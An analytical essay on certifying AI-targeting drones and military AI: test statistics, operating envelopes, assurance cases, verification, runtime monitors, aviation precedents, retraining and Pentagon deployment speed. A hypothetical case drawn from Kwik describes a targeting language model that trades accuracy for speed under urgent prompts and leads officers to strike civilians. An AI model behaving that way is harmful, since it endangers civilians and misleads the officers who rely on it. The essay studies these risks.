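Russia and Ukraine have focused increasingly on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Figures about these drones are easy to find, but few measure recognition. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study from early 2025, reports that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

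That improvement may well be real, because a drone that steers itself no longer needs a radio link that the enemy can jam. But it concerns reaching a target, and a drone could reach the wrong vehicle just as reliably. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" instead of at a precise point. CSIS also reports that software now recognises targets from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and that it counters decoys and camouflage. In the same study, however, CSIS lists trouble with camouflaged targets among the problems that have slowed wider use.

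Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He has no commercial reason to understate what his drones can do, so his remark is more credible than a boast, but it is still an estimate given in an interview. Like every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporter, Aero Center leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

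Speed claims are even weaker evidence, because a system that was wrong half the time could be just as fast as an accurate one. For example, UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* advertises detection of Russian equipment in 2.2 seconds.

Drones with AI are becoming more common in the war, as LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports, and some may no longer wait for an operator. In *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, Katola (2026) writes that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage, with readable object-recognition software on it. One incident can't give an error rate, which would require knowing how many such drones flew, what each one attacked, and what the Russian operators had meant them to attack. A drone usually destroys its records when it explodes, and the target is often in territory where only the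 enemy can inspect it. None of these accounts from Ukraine contains a measured rate of unintended engagements.

### What a narrow operating envelope buys

If nobody can test a weapon in every condition, the obvious response is to certify it for fewer conditions. In *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion*, Blasch, Bin and Liu (2021) propose tying certification of image recognition to the expected operating conditions, with a published manual that includes warnings about what the system can't do. If the munition may be used only on dry days over open farmland, the testers don't need results for snow, cities or night.

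A well-chosen limit can also solve the problem in the harvest example. That model attacked nine in ten armoured vehicles and one in a thousand others. By Bayes' rule, it stays within one unintended engagement per hundred attacks only where at least one vehicle in ten is armoured. The certificate could make that a condition of use, which would permit the weapon near the front and forbid it among the harvest traffic. Someone would then have to estimate the mix of vehicles before each launch, probably from recent drone footage.

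Narrow use also makes mistakes easier for people to notice. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the US Air Force's battle-network programme, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators with a narrow task keep a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like, so they can check the AI's work. The munition's operators can do this only before launch, while the radio link holds, or after the explosion.

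A weapon restricted to the conditions it was tested in, such as dry daylight over open farmland, spends much of the war in storage. If half of all hours are daylight, two-thirds of those are dry, and a third of the front is open farmland, the weapon is usable about one-ninth of the time, assuming these conditions are independent. Matviyuk thinks autonomous targeting works for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged", which excludes much of the present Ukrainian front.

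An enemy can also put an area outside the envelope by setting out a few dozen purpose-built decoys, which the munition's certificate excludes. The army must then stop using the munition there or use it without a valid certificate. A commander who is short of artillery shells will be tempted to keep using it.

### Noticing that the weapon has left it

An operator can check some limits before launch with a clock, a map and a weather report. The mix of vehicles in the target area is harder to check, because a column of refugees can enter the area after launch.

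The model's own flags offer a clue. With the rates used earlier, 95 per cent for armoured vehicles and 2 per cent for other objects, the model flags nearly half of all objects on the range but only about 3 per cent in the field. The operator can turn that around to estimate how many of the objects are armoured:

> share of armoured vehicles = (share of objects flagged − 0.02) ÷ 0.93

If the model flags 3 per cent of objects, about 1 per cent are armoured vehicles, and the operator should call the munition off. This calculation works only if the two rates stay as they were in the tests. Suppose snow doubles the false-alarm rate to 4 per cent. The model now flags 491 objects in 10,000, and the formula gives 313 armoured vehicles when there are only 100. The operator would think about 60 per cent of the flags were right, when only 19 per cent were. The check can therefore falsely reassure the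 operator when appearance and proportions change together.

Software that flags unfamiliar images might detect the snow, but Almansour and Tonguz found that checks on single images, when set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones, also flagged 83 to 88 per cent of familiar ones. Checks on groups of 16 to 64 images generally worked better, but they can't run until enough images have accumulated. Blasch and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could turn its AI off in fog and return control to the driver, but the munition has no driver, so it would have to disarm itself and land.

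The remaining way to find out is to look at what the munitions hit. If the true rate were one unintended engagement in a hundred attacks, there would be less than a 2 per cent chance of two or more in the first 20. An army could agree in advance to stop using the munition if that happened, provided it could inspect all 20 targets.

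## Evidence beyond counting test results

If an army withdraws the munition only after two unintended engagements, it has already attacked two wrong targets, so it needs evidence before launch. But 299 test attacks give little evidence about conditions that nobody thought to test. Engineers in other industries supplement their tests with a written argument that explains how the evidence fits together. They also prove some properties mathematically and add monitors that can stop the system while it is operating.

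### An assurance case for the munition

An assurance case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers split this claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that the committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning considered two documents built around such cases: UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless vehicles, and AMLAS, guidance from the University of York.

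For the munition, the top claim is the sentence on its certificate. A short case might support it with four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the images cover every kind of vehicle in the operating envelope, with correct labels | Records of where the images came from, labels from a second team | Nobody listed the vehicle that causes the trouble |
| Model: the frozen model makes few enough errors on the munition's own chip | Test-set scores, 299 attacks without a failure | Errors may cluster in one rare combination of conditions |
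| Envelope: units will use the munition only where the certificate holds | Operating manual, training records, recent drone footage | Traffic changes after launch, and the enemy adapts |
| Abort: the munition breaks off when it crosses a limit | Proofs about the code, flights with deliberate faults | The munition may not detect that it has crossed one |

The model claim mentions the chip because engineers usually train a model on large computers and then convert it to run on a small one. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the conversion can introduce subtle discrepancies. Scores from the large computers would then be evidence about a slightly different model from the one on the chip.

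A reviewer also has to ask whether the four claims together are enough. In the harvest example they weren't, so the envelope needs a minimum share of armoured vehicles as well.

Even with that addition, the envelope claim is the weakest of the four because it depends on future traffic and on an enemy who wants it to be false, whereas testers can examine the data, the model and the abort function before launch. The person who estimates the mix of vehicles before launch is also likely to want to launch.

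Doubts about separate claims add up. If reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each of the four claims, and their doubts are independent, they should be only about 81 per cent sure that all four are true (0.95<sup>4</sup>). To be 95 per cent sure of all four, they would need to be almost 99 per cent sure of each. These percentages are the reviewers' judgements, whereas the certificate's 95 per cent comes from counting attacks.

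People who already believe a system is safe tend to write a safety case that supports that belief. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the key dangers, and blamed a widespread assumption that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. An outside reviewer has less reason to make that assumption. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) makes independence part of its definition of certification. For the munition, the army could pay a separate team to look for flaws in the case, perhaps starting by asking to see the images of trailers carrying pipes.

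### What engineers can prove about a network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For an image model, the set is usually all the images close to a particular one. Take an image x, and let every pixel value rise or fall by up to ε. The property is that the label never changes:

> for every image x′ with |x′<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>| ≤ ε at every pixel i, label(x′) = label(x)

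A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, so even tiny changes produce far more images than anyone could try. Verification software works with ranges instead. Suppose a toy network receives two pixels, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, and computes

> score = max(0, a − b) + max(0, a + b − 0.5)

The score is 0.5, and the threshold for attack is 0.85. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.2 and 0.4. The first term is then at most 0.4 and the second at most 0.5, so the score can't exceed 0.9, which is too high a limit to rule out an attack. But the two terms can't both reach their maximum, because the first needs a small b and the second a large one. If the software splits the range of b at 0.3 and treats each half separately, the upper limit is 0.8 in both, which proves that no permitted change triggers an attack.

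This method is called branch and bound. Durand and colleagues explain that it can also produce counterexamples, which here would be permitted images that change the label. Engineers can use these to improve the model. The software often runs out of time, because each round of splitting can double the number of pieces, and 20 rounds can produce a million.

Durand and colleagues described these tools in 2023 as limited to small networks with a simple structure. Size alone is now a poor guide to whether the tools can handle a network. Developers compare their tools in an annual competition. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the seventh round for July 2026. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 25 benchmarks available. The benchmarks have ranged from collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The munition's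 model could easily be smaller than VGG-16.

How much the input may change matters at least as much as the size of the network. A tool may succeed on a huge network when only a few pixels can vary but fail on a small one when all of them can. The software found no proof for almost half the images, even with Le and Cao's small digit-reading models.

Proofs of this kind also leave most of the munition's certificate unsupported. A camouflage net changes many pixels by much more than these tools can usually handle. The proofs also show only that the model's output is stable, not that it is accurate. If the model labels a grain trailer as a tank, a proof of robustness only guarantees that it will keep doing so when the lighting changes slightly.

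Engineers can prove more useful things when the inputs have a physical meaning. The small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks take five numbers that describe the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft. Engineers can directly write a safety rule such as "if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not output 'all clear'". Other tools analyse a network together with the machine it steers and calculate every position the machine could reach. They might prove that a learned autopilot keeps the munition inside its box, provided the equations of flight and the assumed wind are right.

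### Why "civilian" can't be a property of an image

Ideally, engineers would prove that the munition never attacks a civilian vehicle. That would require defining the set of all images that show one, and nobody can describe a civilian tractor in pixel values. Engineers could instead train a second model to recognise civilian vehicles, then prove that the munition never attacks when that model's score is high. But the proof would cover only how the munition responds to the score, so if the second model missed a tractor, the munition could attack it without violating the proved property.

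More labelled images wouldn't solve the problem either, because civilian status isn't always visible. If a lorry looks the same whether it carries grain or soldiers, a model that receives only the image can't classify it correctly every time.

Surrender has visible signs, but a crew faking surrender can produce the same image as a sincere one. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that software can check. The laws of war are vaguer than most engineering standards.

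For the munition, engineers should probably focus on the ordinary code around the model. They could prove that the warhead never arms while the position reading is outside the box, or that an abort order always overrides an attack. But if the enemy fakes the satellite signal, the position reading can be wrong, and the code can behave exactly as proved while the munition is two kilometres from where it should be.

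### Monitors that stop the weapon

A runtime monitor is a simpler component that checks a learned one during use and stops or restricts it when it crosses set limits. Monitors for area and time are ordinary code that checks the munition's position against a map or its operating time against a clock. Unfamiliar images are harder to detect. One common method measures how far the model's internal values for the current image are from those for its training images, and the munition aborts if the distance exceeds a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and a stricter one stops more valid attacks as well as more mistaken ones.

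Suppose that, without a monitor, the munition would make 10 unintended engagements in 1,000 attacks. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of errors stops nine of them, which cuts the rate from 1 per cent to about 0.1. If it also stops 5 per cent of the 990 good attacks, about 50 flights are wasted. For an error rate e, a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f, the formula is

> rate with monitor = e(1 − c) ÷ [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

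| Errors caught | Good attacks stopped | Attacks left out of 1,000 | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 1,000 | 1.00% |
| 90% | 5% | 941 | 0.11% |
| 95% | 85% | 149 | 0.34% |
| 30% | 5% | 947 | 0.74% |

The third row uses roughly the rates that Almansour and Tonguz found for checks on single images. It assumes that all the munition's errors come from unfamiliar images and all its good attacks from familiar ones. That monitor catches more errors than the one in the second row, but it stops so many good attacks that a larger share of the remaining attacks are unintended. The army would also need almost seven launches for every attack.

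The fourth row shows what can happen when testers measure the catch rate in the wrong conditions. They might find that the monitor catches 90 per cent of errors caused by snow and strange camera angles. If the enemy then puts pipes on farm trailers, the images may look much like the tanks in the training data, and the monitor may raise no alarm. A catch rate of 30 per cent makes the munition only slightly safer than having no monitor.

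Testers also need a sample of errors to measure the monitor's catch rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it stops at least 90 per cent of errors, they need to see it stop 29 out of 29. At one error per hundred attacks, they would have to fly about 2,900 attacks to collect 29 errors, almost as many as they would need to establish a rate of one in 1,000 by counting alone. They can avoid most of those flights by provoking errors, but the measured catch rate then applies only to the errors they know how to provoke.

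*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies that support the same conclusion. One found that testers could obtain procedures and expected results more easily for a component's normal behaviour than for its abnormal behaviour. Another concluded that monitoring the health of software in use adds a layer of safety but can't replace verification or certification.

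A monitor is less likely to protect an object that a loitering munition passes many times. Suppose the model mistakes a tractor for a tank on each of ten passes, and the monitor has an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping the attack each time. The chance that it stops all ten is 35 per cent. The munition should therefore record where the monitor stopped an attack and not attack there again, or end its flight after the first stopped attack.

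### When aborting is dangerous

Weapons have an advantage over aircraft when their software encounters something unfamiliar. Not attacking usually does no harm to people nearby, whereas an airliner can't simply stop in mid-air.

A munition that dives at 50 metres a second and needs 100 metres to pull out can't break away in the last two seconds. It can disarm its warhead, but it will still hit whatever is below. If it pulls out in time, it has to land somewhere. The operator may have marked an empty spot an hour earlier, but people could be there by then. Someone may also pick up the disarmed munition, which still contains explosive.

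For a defensive weapon, aborting a shot can be as deadly as attacking the wrong target. If 40 rockets are heading for a field hospital and a monitor wrongly stops 5 per cent of the defending gun's shots, two rockets get through unless the gun has time to fire again. A certificate for that gun would need a limit on wrongful aborts as well as one on unintended engagements.

An enemy can also trigger aborts, for example by spreading brightly coloured sheets over its vehicles so that every image looks unfamiliar to the monitor. The attacker loses munitions without endangering civilians, but a commander who keeps losing flights this way will want to make the monitor less strict or switch it off. Developers therefore have to plan the response to an alarm as carefully as the alarm itself. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026),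 an American report on civil aviation, assessed in-flight monitoring together with such contingency plans. It still concluded that certification needs significant advances before regulators can rely on learned components in safety-critical systems.

### What aviation regulators accept

Civil aviation is the closest model for certifying a learned component, and its regulators have moved slowly. In October 2025 AOPA, an American pilots' association, reported that no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aircraft. The company Daedalean hoped that its system, which uses cameras to detect other aircraft, would be the first.

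Regulators grade each function by the harm its failure could cause, from A for catastrophic down to E for no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude learned components graded A or B, and accept only models trained beforehand on labelled examples. The planned industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has similar limits, and its first edition covers only grades C and D. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date.

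The FAA has worked project by project. In one project, Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The network is graded D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Because it replaces a slower conventional algorithm, the engineers could presumably calculate the right answer for any input they chose. The munition's makers can't do this, because they have no algorithm that gives the right answer for a photograph of a field.

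EASA's first proposed rules, published in November 2025, cover AI that assists or cooperates with people, as Ryan (2026) explains in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. According to the blog 120magl, they exclude systems that keep learning in use and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

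In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) divides aviation AI into levels. Systems at the highest, Level 3, operate with little or no human intervention. EASA's draft guidance of June 2026 explores that level for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but it doesn't approve either.

EASA has concentrated on how developers select data and train the model. The FAA worries that the planned standard focuses too much on this process and too little on the finished model. It wants measurements such as the model's expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Certifying a weapon requires both kinds of evidence. Measurements are better for finding out how often the munition confuses tractors with tanks, but only records of the data are likely to reveal that someone tampered with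 the training images.

### Why regulators began with frozen models

Conventional aviation standards require engineers to trace every line of code to a requirement. The FAA points out that nobody can trace a neural network's thousands of weights to the requirements they are supposed to meet. Software testers also normally measure how much of a program their tests have run. This check does not work for a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can therefore score 100 per cent.

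Regulators have to replace those checks with evidence about the data and the model's measured behaviour. This evidence applies only to the weights that developers tested, so regulators began with frozen models. Freezing the weights gives regulators a fixed model to assess, but it doesn't make the model good.

NATO's airworthiness standard for larger fixed-wing military drones, STANAG 4671, excludes "non-deterministic" flight, meaning flight that nobody has planned in advance or actions that the drone's crew can't predict. A frozen model can therefore fall under the exclusion even if it always gives identical scores for identical images. The munition's search pattern might be predictable enough, but its dive isn't, because the operator doesn't know which vehicle it will choose or when.

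The standard is adapted from rules for light aircraft with a pilot on board. Those rules assume that someone can anticipate what the aircraft will do and correct it, which is probably why the standard doesn't cover flight where nobody can. It doesn't prohibit such flight, but meeting the standard is no evidence that a drone is safe when it flies that way.

### What carries over to weapons

Armies can copy much of aviation's method, including keeping records of every model version and grading functions by the harm they could do. The munition's recognition model would presumably rate A or B, since a mistake can kill a family on a tractor. The munition also attacks without further human action, which puts it at Level 3. Either the rating or the level would place it outside what EASA is ready to accept. An army as cautious as the aviation regulators wouldn't yet let the munition attack alone,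 although it might use the same model to point out vehicles to an operator. Even then, EASA warns that having a human "in the loop" isn't enough. The operator needs a workable role, proper training and a real chance to override the system.

The FAA suggests gaining experience on small drones, where grade D may be appropriate even for systems whose failure could make the drone lose control. This leniency is reasonable when the worst outcome is a drone of a few kilograms crashing in a field, but not when the drone carries a warhead.

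Aircraft also have more ways to check a learned component. In Durand and colleagues' illustrative landing system, the model may fail to detect the runway once in 10,000 approaches, and conventional systems limit and monitor its output. A satellite position and a stored map can show roughly where the runway should be. The munition has a map of its box, but no instrument that can independently confirm whether the vehicle below is a tank. A thermal camera could help, but a tractor's hot engine could look like a tank's.

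Learning from mistakes is also easier in aviation. EASA expects AI systems to record data for monitoring and accident investigations, and airliners fly every day, so evidence builds up quickly. To provide similar data, the munition would have to transmit its last images before impact, over a radio link that the enemy may be jamming.

The evidence for the munition would go out of date much faster than the evidence for an airliner's landing system, because enemy crews adapt to a new weapon, while runways and fog don't change in response to a new landing system.

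## Retraining, updates and the life of a certificate

When enemy crews adapt to the munition, its engineers will want to retrain the model on images of the new tactics. The retrained model has different weights, so the old certificate doesn't cover it. It needs a new certificate even if it is better on average, because it can still be worse at things the old model did well.

Suppose engineers run both versions on the same 10,000 test cases. The old version gets 500 wrong and the new one 400.

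| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 |

The update fixes 300 old errors and creates 200 new ones, which engineers call regressions. The improvement is real, because a split this uneven would turn up only about once in 100,000 comparisons if the update were as likely to break a case as to fix one. But the new version fails on 200 of the 9,500 cases that the old one got right, or about one in 48. If it failed on attacks at the same rate, it would get about six wrong of the 299 that the old version completed without error to earn its certificate.

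The totals also don't show which errors changed. The 300 fixes might be tanks under nets that the old version missed, and the 200 regressions might be tractors that the new version mistakes for tanks. The army would then waste fewer flights but attack more farmers. Engineers who retested only the old version's 500 failures would see the fixes but none of the regressions.

### New weights, new places and new knowledge

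Scheduled retraining changes the model's weights but not the weapon's operating envelope. Earlier test results for the warhead, the engine and the code that keeps the munition within its permitted area remain valid, but those for target recognition lose much of their value.

An army can also send the munition to a new theatre without changing its weights. This move is easier to overlook because the version number stays the same. Testers can reuse old results only for conditions that both theatres share.

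If a munition learns during a mission, its model's weights change in flight. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, compares such learning to a spam filter that keeps up with spammers, and thinks it could be invaluable against an enemy who adapts. But two munitions that fly different routes would end up with different weights, and nobody would have tested either version. Nobody labels the images in flight, so a munition that mistakes a tractor for a tank may learn from the error as if it were correct. Draft treaty language on autonomous weapons also addresses real-time learning.

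Some lawyers fear that such learning would invalidate a legal review as soon as the weapon is used. Kwik thinks this fear is often overstated, because changing individual weights doesn't fundamentally alter how a model behaves. That is reasonable for a handful of weights, but training usually changes many at once, and even a new random seed can change how a model handles unfamiliar data.

A certificate can also become doubtful when people discover a fault that was there all along, even if neither the weapon nor its surroundings have changed. Kwik points out that most rules for repeating a review would miss this case. They apply when the system or its use changes. The American rule, for example, requires a new senior review after substantial changes. A certificate could cover this case by including a term that it lapses when someone finds a serious fault, whatever the cause.

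### What each option costs

The cheapest option is never to update the model. The test results then stay valid for the tested conditions, but those conditions become rarer as the enemy adapts. If the certificate had an expiry date, someone would at least have to check whether the tested conditions still match those in the field.

Retesting everything after each update is the safest and slowest option. Each round of 299 clean attacks takes two months, so quarterly updates would occupy the range for eight months a year. Frequent retesting also makes it more likely that a bad version will pass by chance. If a manufacturer submits twelve versions in a year, each exactly at the limit of one unintended engagement in a hundred attacks, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one will pass. To bring that chance back down to 5 per cent, testers would need 546 clean attacks from each version instead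 of 299.

Retesting only what changed works well for ordinary code, because engineers can trace which functions depend on an altered line. They can't trace the effects of retraining this way, so testers have to compare how the old and new versions behave. They can replay recorded flights through both and examine only the cases in which the decisions differ. If the new version makes one extra attack for every thousand the old one made, and loses hardly any, the share of its attacks that are unintended can be at most about a tenth of a percentage point higher, even if every extra attack is a mistake. Someone then has to identify the vehicles in a few dozen clips instead of thousands.

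However, once the new version dives where the old one flew on, the replayed recording no longer shows what the new version's camera would have seen. Testers would need real flights or a simulator for those cases. The old version also has to be somewhat below the limit, or even a small increase would put the new one over it.

The last option is to approve a range of changes in advance. It depends on regulators being willing to treat certification as a continuing process.

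### Dynamic certification

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the single yes-or-no decision with a list of approved pairs, each a use and a context. Regulators would revise the list as evidence came in. The munition's first pair might be "pointing out vehicles to an operator, over open farmland", and a much later one might be "attacking alone, over farmland without civilian traffic".

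Developers first describe the system's modules, the contexts in which it should work, what counts as success in each, and the variations it should tolerate. In early-phase testing, usually in a laboratory, they check that the modules behave as intended and build a mathematical model of the whole system. Transitional testing moves the system into real surroundings under close control, where testers look for situations that defeat it. In confirmatory testing, people use the system only for approved pairs of use and context while monitors record failures, and supervision relaxes as confidence grows. A bad result at any stage can send the system back to an earlier one, remove a pair from the approved list or lead to a redesign.

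Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio link. The danger is that it lands on a delivery robot. Links fail more often in cities, where concrete buildings weaken the signal, so the model leaves the chance of losing the link as an unknown, p. With invented numbers, take a ten-minute flight, a chance p of losing the link in each minute, and one chance in 100 that a robot is underneath:

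> chance of hitting a robot = [1 − (1 − p)<sup>10</sup>] × 0.01

If regulators accept one collision in 1,000 flights, p can be no higher than about 1 per cent a minute. A suburb where p is 0.1 per cent meets that limit, but a city where it is 2 per cent does not. The designers can work this out before anyone builds the drone, and might then make it land on roofs, where there are no robots. The same calculation would help with the munition's radio link, but less with recognition, because enemies don't use tricks at a stable rate.

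The proposal borrows from how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. A drug first gets approval for limited uses under careful oversight, and wider approval follows if later studies support it. Bakirtzis and colleagues call this an "existence proof" for dynamic certification but accept that the procedures can't transfer directly. One obstacle is that dynamic certification lets developers change modules between stages, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same from trial to trial. After a change, the earlier results describe an older version of the system.

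### How regulators approve planned changes to medical AI

The FDA already approves some changes to medical software before manufacturers make them. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024 had a plan.

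*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made this way. The software, Fibresolve, examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, and the two gave the same result for 96.7 per cent of them. The published accuracy figures imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. For the 29 patients without a lung-capacity measurement, the software used version 1.

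A weapons manufacturer could copy both the paired test and the fallback. The munition's plan might allow retraining on new images of vehicles that the certificate already covers, as long as the attack threshold never drops and no type of civilian vehicle is mistaken for a target more often than before. Adding a new kind of target would still require a new certificate.

Other parts of the Fibresolve update would transfer badly to weapons. The developers had to show that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 at detecting the disease and at ruling it out. That margin is far too wide for a weapon allowed one unintended engagement in a hundred attacks. They also had surgical tissue to support the diagnosis for 94.7 per cent of patients, while an army may never learn what its munition hit. If developers reuse the same test set for successive updates and keep only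 the versions that pass, they will gradually select models that suit that set.

A plan also has to name the changes in advance. Engineers can foresee that they will need pictures of new camouflage, but not what the camouflage will look like or whether training on them will make the system worse at other tasks. Since the manufacturer tests each listed change itself, a test set hidden from its developers would matter even more.

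### Learning from accidents

Kwik's proposal, called Iterative Assessment, deals with faults that testers miss. Reviewers provisionally approve a system before use. Units then report what happens in the field, including harm to civilians, and analysts look for patterns. Commanders immediately change how they use the system, while reviewers take longer to reconsider the approval.

In one of Kwik's two invented cases, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the model misreads a pattern on traditional clothing, but only from a certain angle. Several platoons have similar accidents, and each could dismiss its own as a freak event. Pooled reports would show that the victims were all local civilians. A commander could then withdraw the drones or use them only where no local civilians are present. Kwik thinks it would be unreasonable merely to avoid people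 in distinctive clothes, because the reports don't yet show that clothing is the cause.

Pooling accident reports lets commanders act on a fault sooner. Suppose a fault causes one mistaken killing in every 200 attacks, ten platoons make 20 attacks a week each, and commanders act after two such killings. If the platoons share reports, commanders act after about two weeks, when there have been about two killings. A platoon that relies on its own experience needs about 20 weeks, by which time there have been about 20 across the region. The weapon could cause all of them and still be within a certified limit of one mistaken killing per 100 attacks.

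In the other case, a language model helps officers choose targets. Officers under pressure write their requests in an urgent tone, the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy, and the officers approve strikes on civilians. They learn of this a month later from a campaign group's report. Kwik would suspend the system and be slow to reinstate it even after engineers found the cause, since a model that responds to urgency may also respond to anger or desperation.

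The proposal needs staff, communications and surveillance aircraft that commanders may want for other things. Kwik presents it as good practice, not existing law, and cites research by Hathaway and Khan that found that American data on the effects of strikes was often incomplete. Most assessments focus on whether the strike achieved its military aim and include little about civilians.

### Who bears the first accidents

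Kwik accepts that some first accidents are unavoidable. This is true in general, because any affordable test will miss some rare faults, but a particular accident may still have been avoidable. Kwik concedes in a note that testers might have caught the language model's fault by simulating a high-stress operation, and the drone's by simulating people in local dress from every angle. The number of first accidents depends partly on how much testing an army pays for, and an army that can call these accidents unavoidable has less reason to pay for more.

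These accidents mostly harm civilians living where the fighting is. These civilians may benefit if the weapon replaces a less accurate one, but unlike volunteers in a drug trial, they have not agreed to take part and may not know the weapon is overhead. Doctors can also stop a drug trial if too many people are harmed.

Deployment tests for any fault that earlier trials missed, as it does with ordinary weapons. The greater danger is that an army will deploy a weapon instead of running trials it could have run. Kwik rules this out by assuming that users act in good faith and have already done all the testing and review that the law requires, but a government in a hurry could adopt the reporting system and neglect the testing.

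The law also gives commanders an incentive not to learn about risks. Kwik explains that a commander who didn't know of a risk lacks the guilty mind needed for criminal liability, even if the risk was technically knowable. A commander who collects accident reports learns of the risk and has to act on it, so one who never asks for reports may be safer legally. Armies could weaken this incentive by making reports compulsory, and could reduce the harm by releasing only a few weapons at first and compensating victims.

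### The 30-day rule

In January 2026 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, adopted a strategy that would leave little time for any of this. The strategy covers AI software throughout the department, including office chatbots and targeting support as well as autonomous weapons. Its best-known rule concerns commercial models released to the public, so it may never apply to the munition's recognition model.

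Department of War (2026) requires officials to arrange a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes this a main criterion for buying models. Suppliers must therefore make rapid deployment possible, though the document doesn't require every unit to switch within a month. But it also lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

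The strategy's argument for speed is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This has some merit, because an outdated model also makes mistakes and enemies adapt to it. Suppose an old model gets 4 per cent of its target suggestions wrong and a new one 2 per cent. At 1,000 suggestions a day, each day of delay causes 20 extra errors. But if one new model in ten is faulty and gets 20 per cent wrong, releasing that model untested adds 160 errors a day, compared with the old model, until someone notices.

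The delay from a week-long test that always caught the duds would cause 126 errors on average (0.9 × 20 × 7). The test would prevent an average of 16 errors (0.1 × 160) for each day that a dud would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so it is worth doing if duds usually go unnoticed for more than eight days. A 60-day test is worth doing only if they go unnoticed for more than 67 days. In Kwik's example, the targeting adviser's fault went unnoticed for a month, which would justify a test of a week or two but not two months.

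Software like this is also much quicker to test than a munition. Testers can run thousands of recorded cases overnight, or run the new model beside the old one while staff see only the old one's answers. Thirty days could be plenty for such comparisons, but it leaves little time to learn how officers use the model under pressure, which is where the targeting adviser failed.

Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon needed to clear away barriers, but they argue that "test now, deploy forever" no longer works for generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. They also think rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust and bypass a model when nobody has identified how it fails. In May the department went from one supplier to eight on its most classified networks, without a matching increase in evaluators. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon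 AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February.

Kane and Chaudhry write that the president's June memorandum mandated deployment within a month. The published text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says "without delay" and sets no such deadline, though it provides for a classified annex. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the memorandum drops its predecessor's layers of review before deployment. It still requires testing, and it bars companies from materially modifying a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Testers would then at least know when they have a new version.

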